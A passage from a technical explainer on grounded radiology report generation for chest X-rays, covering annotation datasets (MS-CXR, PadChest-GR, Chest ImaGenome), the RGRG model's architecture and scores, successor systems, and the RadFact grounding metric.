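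- the phrase was very uncertain, such as "there is questionable right lower lobe opacity"
- the phrase was longer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words).

These exclusions make the boxes more reliable, but they also make the test easier than locating findings from real reports. Radiologists often hedge, compare with earlier images and put several findings in one sentence, and a good score on MS-CXR is weak evidence that a model would handle such sentences well.

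Two board-certified radiologists reviewed separate sets of candidates, so MS-CXR has no second reader's box for each phrase and no measure of how well the readers agreed. It also covers selected phrases instead of whole reports, so a report generator's box may be correct even if MS-CXR has no box there.

### Radiologists box every finding in a report: PadChest-GR

Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues (2024) built PadChest-GR to cover complete reports. The dataset has 4,555 X-rays from one hospital in Alicante, Spain, of which 3,099 are abnormal and 1,456 are normal. The reports contain 7,037 sentences about findings that are present and 3,422 about absent findings or normal regions.

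One report includes the sentence "Atelectasia laminar basal izquierda." GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, received the report and its existing disease labels, wrote a separate sentence for each finding and translated it into English. This one became "Left basal laminar atelectasis", a thin band of collapsed lung at the base of the left lung. A radiologist may put three findings in one sentence, and without the split it would be unclear which of them a box marks.

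Fourteen radiologists, nine senior and five junior, did the remaining work. Two of them checked each abnormal study for problems with the image, the report or the list of findings. If they disagreed, as they did on 989 studies, at least two of three senior radiologists had to approve the study. Two radiologists then independently drew one or more tight boxes around each finding.

Suppose one radiologist draws a box of 400 by 60 pixels around the band of atelectasis, and the other draws a box of 440 by 120 pixels that contains it. The IoU is 24,000/52,800, or 0.45. The dataset keeps both, but one has to be the official answer. Coelho de Castro and colleagues applied these rules in order until one set of boxes won:

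1. Any box beats no box.
2. A set with at least 80% of its area inside the other wins, because it is probably more precise.
3. A senior radiologist's boxes beat a junior's.
4. More boxes beat fewer.
5. A smaller total area beats a larger one.

The rules select the smaller box in the example because it lies entirely inside the other. They did not settle 436 findings (7%), so the team chose at random for these.

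For 5,242 findings, another radiologist also drew boxes from the same sentence and image. The median IoU between these boxes and the official ones is 0.530. This suggests that a model's box with an IoU of 0.5 may be about as close to the official one as another radiologist's. ChestX-ray8 has no such comparison with a second reader.

Some of the disagreement is about style. For hazy patterns across the lungs, some radiologists drew several small boxes and others drew one large box around the whole area. Another kind of disagreement doesn't appear in the official boxes. If one radiologist boxed a finding and the other thought it had no clear location, the official set includes the box.

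The text was checked less carefully than the boxes. GPT-4 sometimes cut sentences short and translated some terms too literally, such as "condensation" for "consolidation". The radiologists reviewed the sentences about findings that were present, but Coelho de Castro and colleagues do not describe a similar review of the negative sentences.

### Which sentences get no box?

Bannur and colleagues published a detailed annotation protocol with their report generator, MAIRA-2. They used the protocol to annotate GR-Bench, a private set of US X-rays with 8,580 training examples and 1,231 test examples. A team with some of the same members developed PadChest-GR at the same time, with similar annotation rules.

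Under the protocol, an annotator first decides what kind of statement each phrase is and then draws boxes only for findings.

| Phrase | How the protocol treats it | Box? |
|---|---|---|
| "Left pleural effusion." | A finding | Yes |
| "Right lung is clear." | A normal region | No |
| "No pneumothorax." | An absent finding without a location | No |
| "Diffuse opacity" | An abnormality without a specific location | No |
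| "History of asthma" | Not a description of the image | No |

In Chest ImaGenome, by contrast, "Right lung is clear without pneumothorax" gets a box around the right lung. A model trained on those pairs learns to mark normal regions, which a model trained under the protocol learns to leave unmarked. If either model were tested on the other kind of data, this difference would count as an error even if the model read the X-ray correctly.

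The PadChest-GR radiologists were told to draw no boxes for diffuse disease if the boxes would cover more than half of the image. As a result, 11.7% of the findings that are present have no box. Osteopenia, or low bone density, appears on 13 images but has only one box in total. The MAIRA-2 protocol applies a similar threshold to words, so a term such as "lungs" doesn't count as a location if its box would cover half of the image or more.

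Phrases that compare an X-ray with an earlier one have their own rules. If an effusion has improved, the annotator boxes it on both images. If it has resolved, the annotator boxes it on the earlier image and boxes the corresponding place on the current one. The box on the current image correctly shows what the sentence refers to, but a reader could mistake it for a sign that the effusion is still there. If no earlier image is available, the annotator rejects the phrase.

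Other rules settle unclear cases. A heart described as "borderline" counts as a finding, but one at the "upper limits of normal" generally doesn't. Degenerative changes count even if they are normal for the patient's age, while healed fractures do not. These choices are reasonable, but another team could make different ones, which would change the number of findings a model appears to miss.

### Comparing the three datasets

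| | Chest ImaGenome | MS-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 242,072 | 1,047 (2022 count) | 4,555 |
| Text | Sentences that name a listed region or finding | 1,162 selected phrases | 10,459 sentences from complete reports |
| What the box surrounds | A region of the anatomy | The finding | The finding |
| Who placed the box | Software | A radiologist, often by editing an earlier mark | Two radiologists, independently |
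| Agreement between readers | Average IoU above 0.96 in the gold set | Not measured | Median IoU of 0.530 |
| Hospital | One in Boston | The same one | One in Alicante |

Chest ImaGenome has about 53 times as many images as PadChest-GR, but its boxes are much less specific. Their agreement figures aren't directly comparable. In the Chest ImaGenome gold set, two doctors corrected the same automatic box around a structure with fairly clear edges. In PadChest-GR, two radiologists each drew boxes from scratch, sometimes around a haze with no edges. PadChest-GR's lower figure probably reflects the harder task more than less careful work.

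Chest ImaGenome and MS-CXR also come from the same hospital and share some images. Boecking and colleagues took some of their candidates for MS-CXR from X-rays in Chest ImaGenome, so a model trained on Chest ImaGenome may have been trained on images in the MS-CXR test set. Developers need to exclude the test set's patients from training before they report a score.

*Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that detectors trained on small sets of boxes don't transfer well to scans from elsewhere, which is another reason to test on a second hospital.

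PadChest-GR contains images of different patients from a second hospital. Many of its X-rays are digitised films with a reduced range of greys, and the radiologists could not adjust the contrast while they drew boxes, which makes small pneumothoraces hard to see. Only 10 images have a pneumothorax and seven have a chest drain, whereas MS-CXR has 245 pneumothorax pairs. The most common findings in PadChest-GR include enlarged hearts, elongated aortas and scoliosis. The dataset is therefore poorly suited to studying the chest-tube shortcut.

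### The risk of training and testing on the same automatic pairs

Researchers who train a model on silver annotations can easily test it on silver annotations from patients kept out of training. The model cannot have memorised these patients, but the same software annotated the training and test patients and made the same kinds of mistake in both groups.

Suppose a system gets every region–finding relation right but is scored against the silver annotations. Based on the gold-set results, its precision would be 0.939, which is the software's recall, and its recall would be 0.938, which is the software's precision. A system that reproduced all the software's errors would score 1.0 on both. For comparisons with earlier X-rays, the correct system would have a precision of only 0.762 and a recall of 0.832.

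A model can learn errors that follow a pattern, but not random ones. If the software often attaches atelectasis to both lungs when a sentence names no side, a model may learn to report it in both lungs, and a silver test set would count that mistake as correct.

For this reason, the score of one model that Wu and colleagues trained is hard to interpret. The model compared two X-rays and decided whether signs of fluid in the lungs had improved or worsened, and it was scored as correct in 75.3% of cases. It had 2,987 test cases, too many to have come from the 500 gold patients, so mistakes in the silver labels may account for some of its apparent errors and some of its apparent successes.

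The gold set is a better test because doctors have removed many of the software's errors, though any they overlooked are still there. The release page, *Chest ImaGenome Dataset* (Wu, Agu and colleagues, 2021), lists images to keep out of training and validation. The list covers 1,000 patients, twice as many as the gold set, because the team planned to expand the gold set.

The PadChest-GR radiologists drew their boxes without seeing any software-generated ones, so the boxes are a more independent test of where a finding is. But they can't easily replace the gold set for testing a system that outputs anatomical regions, because a whole lung zone overlaps poorly with a tight box around a small finding.

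## How does RGRG tie each sentence to an anatomical region?

RGRG (Region-Guided Radiology Report Generation) first finds the anatomical regions and then writes about each one separately, whereas TieNet computes each word of a report from the whole image. Tanida and colleagues trained RGRG on the automatic sentence–region pairs in Chest ImaGenome. The network generates each sentence from the features of the box displayed with that sentence.

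### From the image to 29 vectors

One of their examples is an X-ray of a patient with healthy lungs, a breathing tube in the windpipe and a feeding tube that runs through the nose to the stomach. RGRG scales the image to 512 by 512 pixels and passes it to Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, which works in three steps:

1. A ResNet-50 network turns the image into feature maps.
2. A second network uses the feature maps to propose many rectangles that might contain an anatomical region.
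3. A pooling step takes the part of the feature maps under each rectangle and resizes it to a small grid of fixed size. The detector then scores the rectangle for each of the 29 regions and for "background".

RGRG keeps at most one rectangle per region. For the heart, it keeps the rectangle with the highest heart score among those that score higher for the heart than for anything else. If there are none, the heart counts as undetected and RGRG writes no sentence about it.

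Each box has 2,048 small feature maps. RGRG averages each map over its positions, and a learned linear layer reduces the 2,048 averages to a vector of 1,024 numbers. The image is then represented by 29 vectors, one for each region. The averaging discards each feature's position within the box, and the vector doesn't include the box's coordinates. Like the values in a heatmap, the vector may still carry information from outside the box.

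### Which regions get a sentence?

In the training data, regions without a sentence outnumber regions with one by 2.2 to 1, so a typical report covers about nine of the 29 regions. RGRG has a selector, a small network that predicts from a region's vector whether the radiologist would have written about that region.

A second small network predicts from the same vectors whether each region is abnormal. RGRG uses this network only during training, when its errors are used to adjust the detector so that the vectors encode signs of disease. The selector and the language model both take these vectors as input.

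### From a vector to a sentence

The language model is GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters and had further training on abstracts of medical papers. It writes one word or part of a word at a time, using self-attention to combine information from the words so far:

SA(Y) = softmax((Y·W_q)(Y·W_k)ᵀ) · (Y·W_v)

Y has one row of numbers per word, and W_q, W_k and W_v are learned matrices. The first part compares each word with itself and the words before it, and softmax turns the comparisons into weights. The output for a word is the weighted sum of the rows of Y·W_v. (The formula leaves out a scaling factor.)

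Tanida and colleagues add the region with a method called pseudo-self-attention:

PSA(X, Y) = softmax((Y·W_q) · [X·U_k ; Y·W_k]ᵀ) · [X·U_v ; Y·W_v]

X is the region's vector, U_k and U_v are new learned matrices, and the semicolon means that one set of rows is stacked on the other. If the model has written four words, the fourth word now divides its weight among five rows, one for the region and one for each word. It might give 0.4 to the region and 0.6 in total to the words. The region has only one row, so its weight can't show which part of the region mattered.

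GPT-2 writes the sentence for the left lung without access to the right lung's vector or any other sentence. It also gets no separate input for the name of the region, so it has to infer from the region's vector whether it is describing a collarbone or the heart.

Neighbouring regions often produce almost the same sentence. RGRG compares the sentences using BERTScore, which uses a language model's representations of words to measure how similar two texts are. If the score for a pair is above 0.9, RGRG deletes the shorter sentence. It then joins the remaining sentences into a report.

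The generated report for the patient with the two tubes has eight sentences. Like the radiologist's report, it mentions both tubes, the clear lungs and the normal outline of the heart. It puts the tip of the breathing tube 4 cm above the carina, the point where the windpipe divides, while the radiologist put it at 5.5 cm. It also lists four findings as absent that the radiologist did not mention, and Tanida and colleagues judge these to be correct.

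Deleting near-duplicate sentences can weaken the link between text and boxes. If the model generates "The lungs are clear" for each lung, the software keeps only one copy. Unless it also keeps the deleted copy's region, the reader sees a box around one lung beside a sentence about both.

### Training

Tanida and colleagues train the parts of RGRG with a single loss made of four terms:

L = 1.0 · L_obj + 5.0 · L_select + 5.0 · L_abnormal + 2.0 · L_language

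L_obj measures errors in finding and naming the regions, L_select measures errors in choosing which regions get a sentence, L_abnormal measures errors in flagging abnormal regions, and L_language measures errors in predicting each word of the reference sentences. The team chose the four factors by testing on validation images. Only a minority of regions have a sentence, so L_select counts an error on one of them 2.2 times as much as an error on a region without one. L_abnormal counts an error on an abnormal region six times as much as an error on a normal one.

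Training has three stages and took about 45 hours on one graphics processor:

1. The detector trains alone for six passes through the data.
2. The detector trains with the selector and the abnormality classifier for nine passes.
3. The whole system trains together for two passes. In GPT-2, only the matrices that bring in the region vector change.

RGRG trains GPT-2 only on regions that have a sentence, so GPT-2 never learns to leave a region blank and depends on the selector to pass it the right regions.

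### Letting the radiologist choose the region

Besides writing full reports, RGRG has two interactive modes. In anatomy-based generation, it outlines the detected regions, and the radiologist picks some of them in place of the selector. GPT-2 then writes a sentence for each region picked.

In selection-based generation, the radiologist draws a box anywhere on the image. RGRG skips the detection step, pools the features under the drawn box into a vector, and generates text from it.

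### How accurate are the boxes and the selector?

Over all 29 regions, the detector's boxes have an average IoU of 0.887 with the Chest ImaGenome boxes, and it finds 28.8 regions per image on average. The detector therefore learned to reproduce the dataset's automatically generated boxes, which Tanida and colleagues noticed don't always fit the anatomy.

The selector's recall was 0.904 and its precision 0.594. With about nine described regions per image, it would select roughly 14, made up of eight of the nine and six that the radiologist didn't mention. Tanida and colleagues argue that this low precision is to be expected, because whether to mention a normal region depends on the radiologist's preference. Precision was 0.459 for normal regions and 1.0 for abnormal ones, but the 1.0 arises only because the dataset counts every abnormal region as described.

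The abnormality classifier had a recall of 0.911 and a precision of 0.354, so nearly two out of three regions it flagged were normal. These false alarms don't go directly into the report, since RGRG doesn't use the classifier to generate text.

### How accurate are the reports?

To measure clinical accuracy, Tanida and colleagues used CheXbert to label the generated and original reports with five findings: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and effusion. They calculated precision, recall and F1 over all the labels together. They also used METEOR, which scores the word overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. The table compares versions of RGRG with and without the two classifiers.

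| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and GPT-2 only | 0.578 | 0.359 | 0.443 | 0.135 |
| With the abnormality classifier | 0.550 | 0.461 | 0.501 | 0.138 |
| With the selector | 0.498 | 0.551 | 0.523 | 0.161 |
| With both (RGRG) | 0.491 | 0.617 | 0.547 | 0.168 |

For every 100 findings in the radiologists' reports, the simplest version reports 36 correctly and adds 26 that the radiologists didn't report. RGRG reports 62 correctly but adds 64. The classifiers make the system much less likely to miss a finding, but they also more than double the number of false ones.

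The abnormality classifier raises F1 by 0.058 but METEOR by only 0.003, so a score based on word overlap barely changes even when the clinical content changes a lot. The selector helps because GPT-2 would otherwise train on all 29 regions, most of which have no sentence, and learn to produce empty output too often. Adding the selector increased the average report length from 39 to 52 words and punctuation marks.

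RGRG's METEOR score was the highest published at the time, and its F1 was 0.10 above that of the best earlier system that hadn't trained directly on a clinical score. A system that had trained on one reached an F1 of 0.567. Most of the earlier systems' figures come from their own papers, which may have used different test images or processed the text differently. Just converting the original reports to lower case, as some of the other teams seem to have done, raised RGRG's BLEU score for single words from 0.373 to 0.400.

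### Does the sentence belong to its region?

The METEOR score for single sentences, each compared with the reference sentence for its region, was 0.202 for normal regions and 0.064 for abnormal ones. Descriptions of disease vary more in wording than descriptions of normal regions, such as "The lungs are clear", so a correct sentence about an abnormal region can have a low score. But METEOR can't distinguish these sentences from wrong ones, and the abnormal regions matter most to the patient.

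A good box doesn't imply a good sentence. The regions below are among those with the best and worst scores:

| Region | IoU of the box | METEOR of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Left collarbone | 0.841 | 0.294 |
| Carina | 0.542 | 0.229 |
| Spine | 0.950 | 0.165 |
| Heart | 0.837 | 0.110 |
| Left lower lung zone | 0.881 | 0.054 |
| Left upper lung zone | 0.922 | 0.049 |

RGRG locates the left upper lung zone very well but has its lowest sentence score there. Its box is least accurate for the carina, which has one of the better sentence scores.

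Tanida and colleagues defined the anatomy-sensitivity ratio to test whether the sentences are specific to their regions. It is the generated sentences' average score against the references for their own regions, divided by their average score against the references for all the other regions in the same image. A ratio of 1 would mean that the sentences fit any region equally well. RGRG's ratio was 1.938, with an average score of 0.115 for the right region and about 0.059 for the wrong ones.

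The ratio probably understates how specific the sentences are. Chest ImaGenome often attaches the same sentence to several regions, so a sentence for the left lung may match the reference for the right lung exactly.

A ratio near 2 is good evidence for the second claim, that the sentence refers to the region in the box, but not that the sentence describes this particular patient. A program that ignored the image and wrote "Heart size is normal" for every heart and "The lungs are clear" for every lung would also match the right regions much better than the wrong ones.

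### Moving, stretching and scaling the boxes

The drawn-box mode has no reference sentences, because radiologists don't write reports about arbitrary rectangles. Tanida and colleagues simulated it by distorting the dataset's boxes for the first 1,000 test images and scoring the resulting sentences against the references for the original regions. They tested three distortions separately. Take a box 200 pixels wide and 400 high:

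- Position: two random numbers with a mean of 0 set the shift as a share of the box's width and height. Draws of 0.5 and −0.25 move the box 100 pixels to the right and 100 up.
- Aspect ratio: a random factor multiplies the ratio of width to height, and the area stays the same. A factor of 4 changes the box to 400 by 200.
- Scale: a random factor multiplies both sides. A factor of 0.5 shrinks the box to 100 by 200.

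Tanida and colleagues repeated each test with increasingly large distortions. METEOR fell very slowly with changes in aspect ratio and somewhat faster with changes in scale. With changes in position, it quickly fell to the level for sentences paired with the wrong regions. They conclude that a radiologist only has to put the box in about the right place.

METEOR falls in the position test, as we would expect if the sentence follows the box. A box moved from the lower to the upper lung should produce a sentence about the upper lung, which would score poorly against the reference for the lower lung. A nonsensical sentence would also lower the score, so METEOR alone can't show that the new sentence is right.

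One example suggests that RGRG's description often depends on the position of the bounding box. The X-ray shows pneumonia in the lower part of the right lung. When the researchers moved the box up slightly, RGRG described an opacity in the upper lobe. When they moved the box further up, RGRG described clear upper lungs. They believe both descriptions are accurate.

In the same example, RGRG also failed on two boxes, one stretched and one shrunken. It still reported the pneumonia but put it in the upper lobe. Tanida and colleagues suggest that these boxes contained too little of the surroundings to show which part of the lung they covered. Since the vector has no coordinates, GPT-2 has to infer the location from the visual features. The sentence RGRG generates from a box can therefore name a place the box doesn't cover.

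No radiologist drew the boxes in this experiment, and each one started as a box around a whole anatomical region. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tight boxes around a suspicious spot, which a radiologist would probably want to ask about.

### What RGRG misses

The average over five findings hides large differences. The table shows ten of the 14 labels that CheXbert assigns.

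| Finding | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.402 | 0.853 |
| Support devices | 0.732 | 0.687 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.577 | 0.679 |
| Edema | 0.504 | 0.524 |
| Effusion | 0.700 | 0.467 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| Pneumonia | 0.240 | 0.122 |
| Consolidation | 0.132 | 0.055 |
| Lung lesion | 0.217 | 0.004 |
| Fracture | 0 | 0 |

RGRG reported only four in every 1,000 lung lesions, a label that includes nodules and masses. Its accuracy for lung lesions was still 0.957, because most patients have none. One likely cause of the misses is the averaging, since an average nodule fills only about a fourteenth of the box for an upper lung zone. The 2025 paper *Semantically Informed Salient Regions Guided Radiology Report Generation* similarly says that region-focused methods in general remain inadequate for sparse and subtle lesions.

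RGRG scored zero on fractures because its training data, Chest ImaGenome, has no sentences that describe them. It also can't describe objects that belong to no anatomical region, such as surgical clips. Tanida and colleagues suggest a hybrid that would write some sentences from regions and others from the whole image.

RGRG also looks at one X-ray at a time, although many of its training sentences compare two, and this leads to invented comparisons.

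### Contradictions between separately written sentences

Gao, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Anatomy-Guided Radiology Report Generation with Pathology-Aware Regional Prompts*, call RGRG's region selector a potential bottleneck, because GPT-2 never describes a region that the selector rejects. The selector's recall for abnormal regions is 0.906, so it rejects about one in ten of them.

Their other criticism is that separately written sentences can contradict each other. In one of their examples, RGRG correctly describes a moderate effusion on the right and then denies that there is any effusion. A sentence like "There is no pleural effusion" may be true of the left lung, but it becomes false when RGRG joins it to a sentence about the effusion on the right.

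RGRG's duplicate-removal step isn't designed to catch this and could make it worse. "There is no pleural effusion" is longer than "There is pleural effusion", so if BERTScore rated the two as near-duplicates, RGRG would keep the longer sentence and delete the true one.

Two clinicians rated reports from four systems on 100 random test cases without knowing which system had written each report. They marked 14% of RGRG's reports as dangerous, compared with 3% for each of the others. They also found RGRG's reports the most long-winded, which is consistent with its selector picking too many regions. Both clinicians co-wrote the paper, and one of the four systems was their own.

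Writing the sentences separately also keeps RGRG from relying on its earlier sentences instead of the image. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and Subramanian on models that write a report from beginning to end. The more of the preceding text such a model received, the less difference it made whether the image was real or blank.

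### Successors that write the report in one piece

Gao and colleagues keep the 29 region vectors but drop the selector. A second detector detects 21 kinds of abnormality, and each region gets one token that names the abnormality found there or states that there is none. A single language model takes all 29 vectors and their tokens and writes the whole report. Clinical F1 over 14 findings was 0.470, compared with RGRG's 0.447, but fell to 0.381 without the tokens, so most of the benefit came from naming the abnormalities before writing the report.

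Because the model has every region available at once, it has a better chance of avoiding contradictions, but it loses the link between each sentence and a particular region that RGRG was built to provide.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) make a similar trade in *ORID*. Their system divides the chest into five organ regions (lungs, heart, pleura, bones and mediastinum), has a language model describe each one, and estimates how important each is. It then combines everything into one input for the network that writes the report. They left RGRG out of their comparison because, they said, its 24-layer language model makes it hard to reproduce, although several other teams have since tested it.

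Muñiz-De-León, Rosales-de-Golferichs and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2025), in *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention*, aim for a smaller system that needs only one frontal X-ray. Its F1 over five findings rose from 0.137 to 0.337, still well below RGRG's, though the test images differ.

### ChEX: asking about a region or a disease

Müller, Kaissis and Rueckert (2024), from the group that developed RGRG, designed *ChEX* to fix two of RGRG's limits. RGRG doesn't accept questions in words, and it covers only anatomical regions. ChEX accepts a drawn box or a short text, which can name a region, a disease or both. For a text such as "pleural effusion", it predicts up to three boxes and combines their features into one vector, which GPT-2 uses to write a description. ChEX was trained on disease boxes from 15,000 VinDr-CXR images and anatomical boxes from Chest ImaGenome.

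The vector passes through three more layers that also use features from the whole image. This gives GPT-2 context that RGRG lacks, but the sentence no longer depends only on the features pooled from the box.

When ChEX and RGRG both described given boxes, ChEX did better on anatomical regions, with an F1 over 14 findings of 0.533 against RGRG's 0.453. On the MS-CXR boxes, which surround the finding itself, a kind of box RGRG had never trained on, ChEX scored 0.500 and RGRG 0.490, a difference well within the margin of error.

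ChEX places its boxes according to the user's prompt. Müller and colleagues tested images with an opacity in only one lung. If the opacity was on the right and the prompt was "lung opacity in the left lung", the box tended to move to the left lung. They regard this as the expected response. The box marks what the user asked about, so it does not show that there is an opacity there.

ChEX also did badly in a later test of its anatomical boxes. Yang and colleagues gave several systems the names of the regions to describe and checked whether every box reached an IoU of 0.5. RGRG met this threshold for 76% of the descriptions and ChEX for 19%. When the systems were given an all-black image, ChEX wrote 25 descriptions, more than its average of 20.6 for real X-rays.

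### CURE: one model for locating and describing

In *CURE*, Messina, Villa and colleagues (2026) fine-tune Google's MedGemma on instructions such as "Locate the left clavicle" and "Describe the left clavicle". A third type of instruction asks for both. The model writes the box's coordinates as text and then the description, so, as in MAIRA-2, its structure doesn't guarantee a link between the box and the description.

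The main innovation is in how CURE picks its training examples. At regular intervals, the team tests the model on each data source i and calculates a score from the accuracy of its boxes and text:

s_i = α · IoU_i + (1 − α) · CXRFEScore_i

CXRFEScore measures how well the facts in two texts agree, and α sets the balance. A source with score s_i has error e_i = 1 − s_i, and the chance of drawing the next example from it is e_i divided by the sum of all the errors. If three sources score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, their errors are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and their chances are 17%, 33% and 50%. CURE applies the same idea to regions, so it more often draws the regions that it locates or describes badly.

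Messina and colleagues argue that models such as MAIRA-2 learn to associate a marked region with disease. In their example, MAIRA-2 finds the left collarbone correctly and reports a fracture that isn't there. Across six regions, CURE reduced such hallucinations by 18.6%.

CURE has no selector, so the list of regions in the instructions determines what goes into the report. Yang and colleagues note that a longer list raises recall and lowers precision, the same trade-off that RGRG's selector is meant to manage. In their tests, CURE took 65 seconds per report and RGRG took two.

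### RadCarve: one sentence for several regions

Yang and colleagues dispute that a sentence belongs to a single region. In the Chest ImaGenome training data, 85% of the region sets attached to statements contain at least two regions. Some of this is duplication, since a sentence about the right lower lung zone is nearly always also attached to the whole right lung. After they removed such overlaps, 71% of the sets still had two or more regions. RGRG splits these sets by region, so "The lungs are clear" becomes one training example for the right lung and another for the left.

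The RadCarve system predicts sets of regions from the image and writes one piece of text from all the vectors in each set. In a test of this choice, retraining RadCarve with single regions lowered recall over 14 findings from 0.507 to 0.393 but hardly changed precision. The share of exact duplicate sentences rose from 14% to 31%. This is good evidence that splitting sentences shared by several regions causes a system to miss findings.

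They also tested whether each system attached its own sentences to the right regions. They paired generated and reference texts by content, then divided the number of regions attached to both texts by the number attached to at least one. A pair counted as correct if this ratio was at least 0.5. RadCarve had an F1 of 0.451, RGRG 0.185 and ChEX 0.089.

The test favors RadCarve because it defines the right answer as a set of regions. If a sentence belongs to three regions and RGRG gives one of them, the match is 0.33. About a quarter of the reference sets have three or more regions, so RGRG can't fully match them. For sentences about a single region, the average match was almost the same, 0.317 for RGRG and 0.322 for RadCarve. RGRG also wrote 2.6 times as many pieces of text as the references contain, which lowered its precision.

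RadCarve still writes each piece of text separately, so nothing in its design rules out contradictions between them.

### Where RGRG's scores stand now

Yang and colleagues ran the systems on the same images in 2026. They left MAIRA-2 and CURE out of the PadChest-GR test because both had been trained on reports from that source. The table gives F1 for complete reports.

| System | Chest ImaGenome, five findings | Chest ImaGenome, 14 findings | PadChest-GR, five findings | PadChest-GR, 14 findings |
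|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadCarve | 0.566 | 0.534 | 0.398 | 0.508 |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.551 | 0.526 | – | – |
| RGRG | 0.546 | 0.497 | 0.309 | 0.450 |
| CURE | 0.544 | 0.458 | – | – |
| ChEX | 0.523 | 0.481 | 0.254 | 0.317 |

On the data it was built for, RGRG still performs close to systems with up to 11 times as many parameters. The comparison isn't entirely even. Every system received only one frontal X-ray, although MAIRA-2 can also use other views and clinical information. MAIRA-2, CURE and ChEX may also have trained on some of the test images, which would favor them. On the Spanish images, RGRG's F1 over five findings was much lower.

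An early version of ReXrank, a public leaderboard for report generators, ranked RGRG third of ten systems on MIMIC-CXR. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) later compared 24 systems using a score based on clinically significant errors. RGRG came 16th on MIMIC-CXR, sixth on IU-Xray, 18th on CheXpert Plus and 13th on a private set of 10,000 studies from 67 US sites.

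Scores in the middle of the ranking are close together. On the private set, RGRG scored 0.458 and the winner 0.475, and RGRG ranked seventh on another of the clinical scores. The CheXpert Plus result is based on only 62 studies. The MIMIC-CXR result may overstate RGRG's performance, because Chest ImaGenome divides the images differently from MIMIC-CXR's official split, so some of the test images may have been in RGRG's training data.

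Even the best system wrote reports without significant errors for only 43% of the abnormal studies in the private set.

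## How do newer systems box each finding, and how are they scored?

RGRG boxes whole anatomical regions, so a sentence about a nodule comes with a box many times the nodule's size. In 2024, Bannur and colleagues at Microsoft released MAIRA-2, which writes the findings section of a report and boxes each finding that has a location. Later systems differ in whether they choose the location together with the finding, after the whole report, or before the text about that region.

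### MAIRA-2: the sentence, then the box

MAIRA-2 scales the frontal X-ray to 518 by 518 pixels and divides it into 1,369 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. An image encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a small adapter network converts these lists into input for Vicuna, a language model with seven billion parameters. Bannur and colleagues trained the adapter and the language model but kept the image encoder fixed. The model can also take a side view, the previous X-ray with its report, and the reason for the examination.

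A language model writes text as a series of tokens, so the team added 200 tokens for positions, 100 for the distance from the left edge and 100 for the distance from the top. Four tokens make a box, two for the top left corner and two for the bottom right. After "small left pleural effusion", for example, the model might write tokens for 56 across, 60 down, 88 across and 84 down. A finding in both lungs can get two boxes.

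On an image 1,024 pixels wide, each of the 100 steps covers about 10 pixels, so rounding can move an edge by up to 5 pixels. This could lower the IoU of a perfectly located box to 0.74 for the average ChestX-ray8 nodule, which is 74 pixels wide, and to 0.95 for the average heart box. Putting the box in the wrong place lowers IoU much more than rounding does.

MAIRA-2 writes the box after the sentence, so the box depends on the words and can't have influenced them. This matters to anyone who takes the box as the reason for the sentence.

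The training set has 510,848 examples, of which 72,226 (14%) are grounded reports. Of these, 69,043 come from a private collection of X-rays from US hospitals and 3,183 from PadChest-GR. Other examples pair an X-ray with a report that has no boxes, or with a single phrase and its boxes from MS-CXR. An instruction in the input sets the type of output, so one model can write a plain report, write a grounded report or locate a given phrase.

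Yang and colleagues found that MAIRA-2's text got higher clinical scores on MIMIC-CXR images when it wrote plain reports than when it wrote grounded ones. Writing boxes may make the text somewhat less accurate, but the training data could also explain the gap, since 158,555 of the plain training reports came from MIMIC-CXR and none of the grounded ones did.

### Scoring a grounded report with RadFact

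A grounded report can be wrong in its words or its boxes, and Bannur and colleagues built RadFact to measure both kinds of error. A language model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, judges whether the radiologist's reference report supports each sentence of the generated report. RadFact then checks the boxes of the supported sentences.

| Measure | Out of | RadFact counts |
|---|---|---|
| Logical precision | All generated sentences | Those that the reference supports |
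| Grounding precision | Generated sentences that have a box and that the reference supports | Those with a well-placed box |
| Spatial precision | All generated sentences that have a box | Those that the reference supports and that have a well-placed box |

To measure recall, RadFact swaps the roles of the two reports. Logical recall is the share of the radiologist's sentences that the generated report supports. Grounding recall is the share of the radiologist's supported, boxed sentences whose location the generated boxes also match. Spatial recall divides the same count by the number of all the radiologist's boxed sentences, supported or not.

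Suppose a system writes 14 sentences, ten with a box and four without, such as "No pneumothorax". The reference supports all four unboxed sentences and five of the boxed ones. Four of those five have a well-placed box, and the fifth is a left effusion with a box on the right lung. The scores are:

- logical precision: 9 out of 14, or 64%
- grounding precision: 4 out of 5, or 80%
- spatial precision: 4 out of 10, or 40%.

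The five unsupported boxed sentences lower spatial precision but don't affect grounding precision, so a system can have high grounding precision even when half of its boxes accompany false statements. Spatial precision is grounding precision times the share of boxed sentences that the reference supports. In this example, spatial precision is 80% × 50% = 40%.

A box counts as well placed if at least half of its pixels lie inside the boxes of the reference sentences that support it. For one predicted box, this is the same as requiring an IoBB of at least 0.5, so precision shares IoBB's bias toward small boxes. For example, a 100 by 100 pixel box inside a radiologist's 200 by 200 pixel box passes.

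Recall instead favors large boxes, because RadFact tests whether at least half of the radiologist's pixels lie inside the generated box. The small box covers only a quarter of them and fails. A generated box of 400 by 400 pixels around the same finding passes on recall but fails on precision. If a single box passes both tests, the overlap is at least half of each box, so the IoU is at least 1/3. Precision figures alone don't show whether boxes are too small.

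RadFact also treats the radiologist's report as complete. If the system correctly describes an old rib fracture that the radiologist didn't mention, the sentence counts as unsupported.

### MAIRA-2's scores in 2024

Bannur and colleagues tested MAIRA-2 on GR-Bench, their private set of US X-rays, and on the public PadChest-GR.

| RadFact measure | GR-Bench (1,231 images) | PadChest-GR (915 images) |
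|---|---|---|
| Logical precision | Above 70% | 56% |
| Logical recall | Above 70% | 51% |
| Grounding precision | 69% | 80% |
| Grounding recall | Above 90% | 77% |
| Spatial precision | 34% | 37% |

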